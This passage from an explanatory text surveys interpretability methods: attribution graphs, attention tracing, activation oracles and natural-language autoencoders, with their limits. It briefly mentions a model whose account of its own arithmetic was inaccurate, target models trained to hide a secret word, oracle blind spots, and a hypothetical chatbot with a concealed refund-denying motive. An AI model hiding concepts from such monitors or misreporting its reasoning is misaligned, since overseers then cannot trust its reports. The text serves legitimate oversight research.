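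Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They judged this without a fixed criterion and chose the prompts themselves, so the share for ordinary conversations could be quite different. Their published cases are successes, and even in these they believe they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. In one failure, a user disguised a request for malicious code with odd spelling. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

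A graph also takes time to read. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained person can usually get the overall picture in one to two hours, with more time for the experiments. At that rate, reading graphs for one word in each of 1,000 complaints would take about six to twelve months of full-time work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for making such graphs, so other groups can check the method on models they have access to. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interactive graphs, describes replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

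### Adding attention to the graphs

A graph made with fixed attention weights doesn't show why a model attends to one word and not another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model copied that word.

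Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, much as Friedman and colleagues did to derive their rules. Further terms cover a constant bias and whatever the features fail to reconstruct. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to a connection in the graph, to find which scores to explain.

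In the "Aunt Sally" sentence, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. An earlier group of heads had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by copying information from the word before it. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the attention calculation at "Sally", the model stopped copying the name and predicted common names for aunts instead.

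The method's results can also contradict a procedure that seems obvious. When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads responds if the colour and the fruit match, and another responds if they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". There was no clear evidence of the more obvious procedure, in which the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with "yellow".

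The extended graphs still have gaps. A word's high score matters only in comparison with the scores of other words, and researchers have to look for important competing words by hand. The new version also uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, which makes the steps through MLP layers more complex and perhaps more specific to each prompt. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the researchers found features that mark the correct option, but error nodes hid much of how the model identified it.

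### Models that put activations into words

Asking the model how it reached its answer is a much quicker way to get a description, but its explanation may be wrong. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one, but Lindsey and colleagues found that it had used parallel pathways for the sum's size and last digit. Researchers have therefore trained separate models to describe activations.

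*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. Earlier systems of this kind had narrow uses, such as describing a model's beliefs about the user, while an activation oracle should be able to answer any question. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the usual design. The oracle's prompt contains the number of a layer, some placeholder tokens and a question. At each placeholder, the researchers add the direction of the target model's activation $h_k$ to the oracle's own activation $r_k$:

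$$r_k' = r_k + \lVert r_k\rVert\,\frac{h_k}{\lVert h_k\rVert}.$$

The rescaling keeps the input within the range the oracle can handle, but it discards the length of $h_k$. If the target's activation had the same direction but twice the length, the oracle would get the same input.

Training uses about one million examples with known answers, including questions about the target's system prompt (instructions that a developer places before the conversation), yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of the words around the saved activations. The oracle and the target are usually the same chat model with different adapters, which are small sets of added weights.

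This shared knowledge makes it harder to tell whether an answer comes from the activation. Suppose someone saves an activation while the shop's chatbot reads the complaint, and asks the oracle, "Does the customer want a refund for the broken kettle?" The oracle could answer "yes" from the question alone. A useful control is to ask the same question with an activation from an unrelated conversation. If the oracle still answers "yes", its answer is not evidence about the chatbot.

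*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that earlier oracles could generalise to unfamiliar data and recover information that a target model had learned in further training, even when its input text did not contain it. The paper's own target models play a game in which they have to use a secret word internally without revealing it. An oracle trained on activations from these models can develop a blind spot for particular concepts, although the training might be expected to make it better at finding the word. The target may therefore still be using a concept that the oracle doesn't mention.

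### Rebuilding an activation from its description

For most activations, nobody has a correct description to use as a training example. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for one by training two language models together. A verbaliser turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone:

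$$h \;\longrightarrow\; \text{description} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat h.$$

The closer $\hat h$ is to $h$, the better the score. Anthropic says the first descriptions are uninformative and the reconstructions inaccurate, but both improve during training. The researchers use the method to audit models, including to look for things a model represents but doesn't write.

A good reconstruction is evidence that the text contains much of the information in the activation, but it doesn't guarantee that every statement in the text is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say only that the descriptions "read as plausible interpretations" and become more informative by their measures.

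Suppose the verbaliser describes an activation from the kettle complaint as "an angry customer who has complained before and expects a refund". The words "angry" and "refund" may be enough for a close reconstruction, in which case mentioning an earlier complaint doesn't lower the verbaliser's score, even if that complaint is invented. The invention could even raise the average score if most angry customers in the training texts had complained before. Mentioning an earlier complaint would then usually help the reconstructor, though it would be false for a customer writing for the first time.

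An evaluator could delete one claim at a time and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. If deleting "has complained before" makes no difference, the score doesn't support that claim. If the reconstruction gets worse, the claim may be true, or it may be false but often occur alongside what is true, so the evaluator would still have to check it another way. Testing the descriptions with a separately trained reconstructor would also help, because two models trained together could come to use a word in a way that helps reconstruction but misleads a human reader.

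### Which errors can be caught

The three kinds of description differ in what they cover and in how someone could discover a mistake:

| | Sentence about a feature | Attribution graph | Words for an activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All texts | One output on one prompt | Selected activations from one run |
| Precision | Often too broad, and vague about strength | Numerical connections between roughly labelled features | Can be detailed, but the details may be invented |
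| Possible test | Predict the feature's activity on new texts | Change features and compare the effects with the graph | Check claims against known facts, or rebuild the activation |

A wrong description of a feature is easiest to catch when it is written as a sentence, because the sentence implies a prediction about every text. If someone describes a feature as "customer is angry", a tester can run the model on polite and angry complaints and count how often the feature's activity doesn't match the description. The test is only as good as the choice of complaints, but anyone with access to the feature can add more.

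A graph makes more specific predictions about a single case than a description in words does, so an intervention can contradict one of its connections. Omissions from the graph are harder to notice, because a feature missing from the transcoder appears only as part of an error node, with no label to suggest what an experimenter could change.

How hard it is to check a description of an activation depends on what the description claims. An evaluator could write 100 complaints, mention an earlier complaint in half of them, and count how often the verbaliser correctly says whether there was one. The error rate would help in judging the same claim about other customers. It would help much less in judging a claim that the chatbot was refusing refunds to save the shop money, because nobody has a set of activations for which they already know whether that motive is present.
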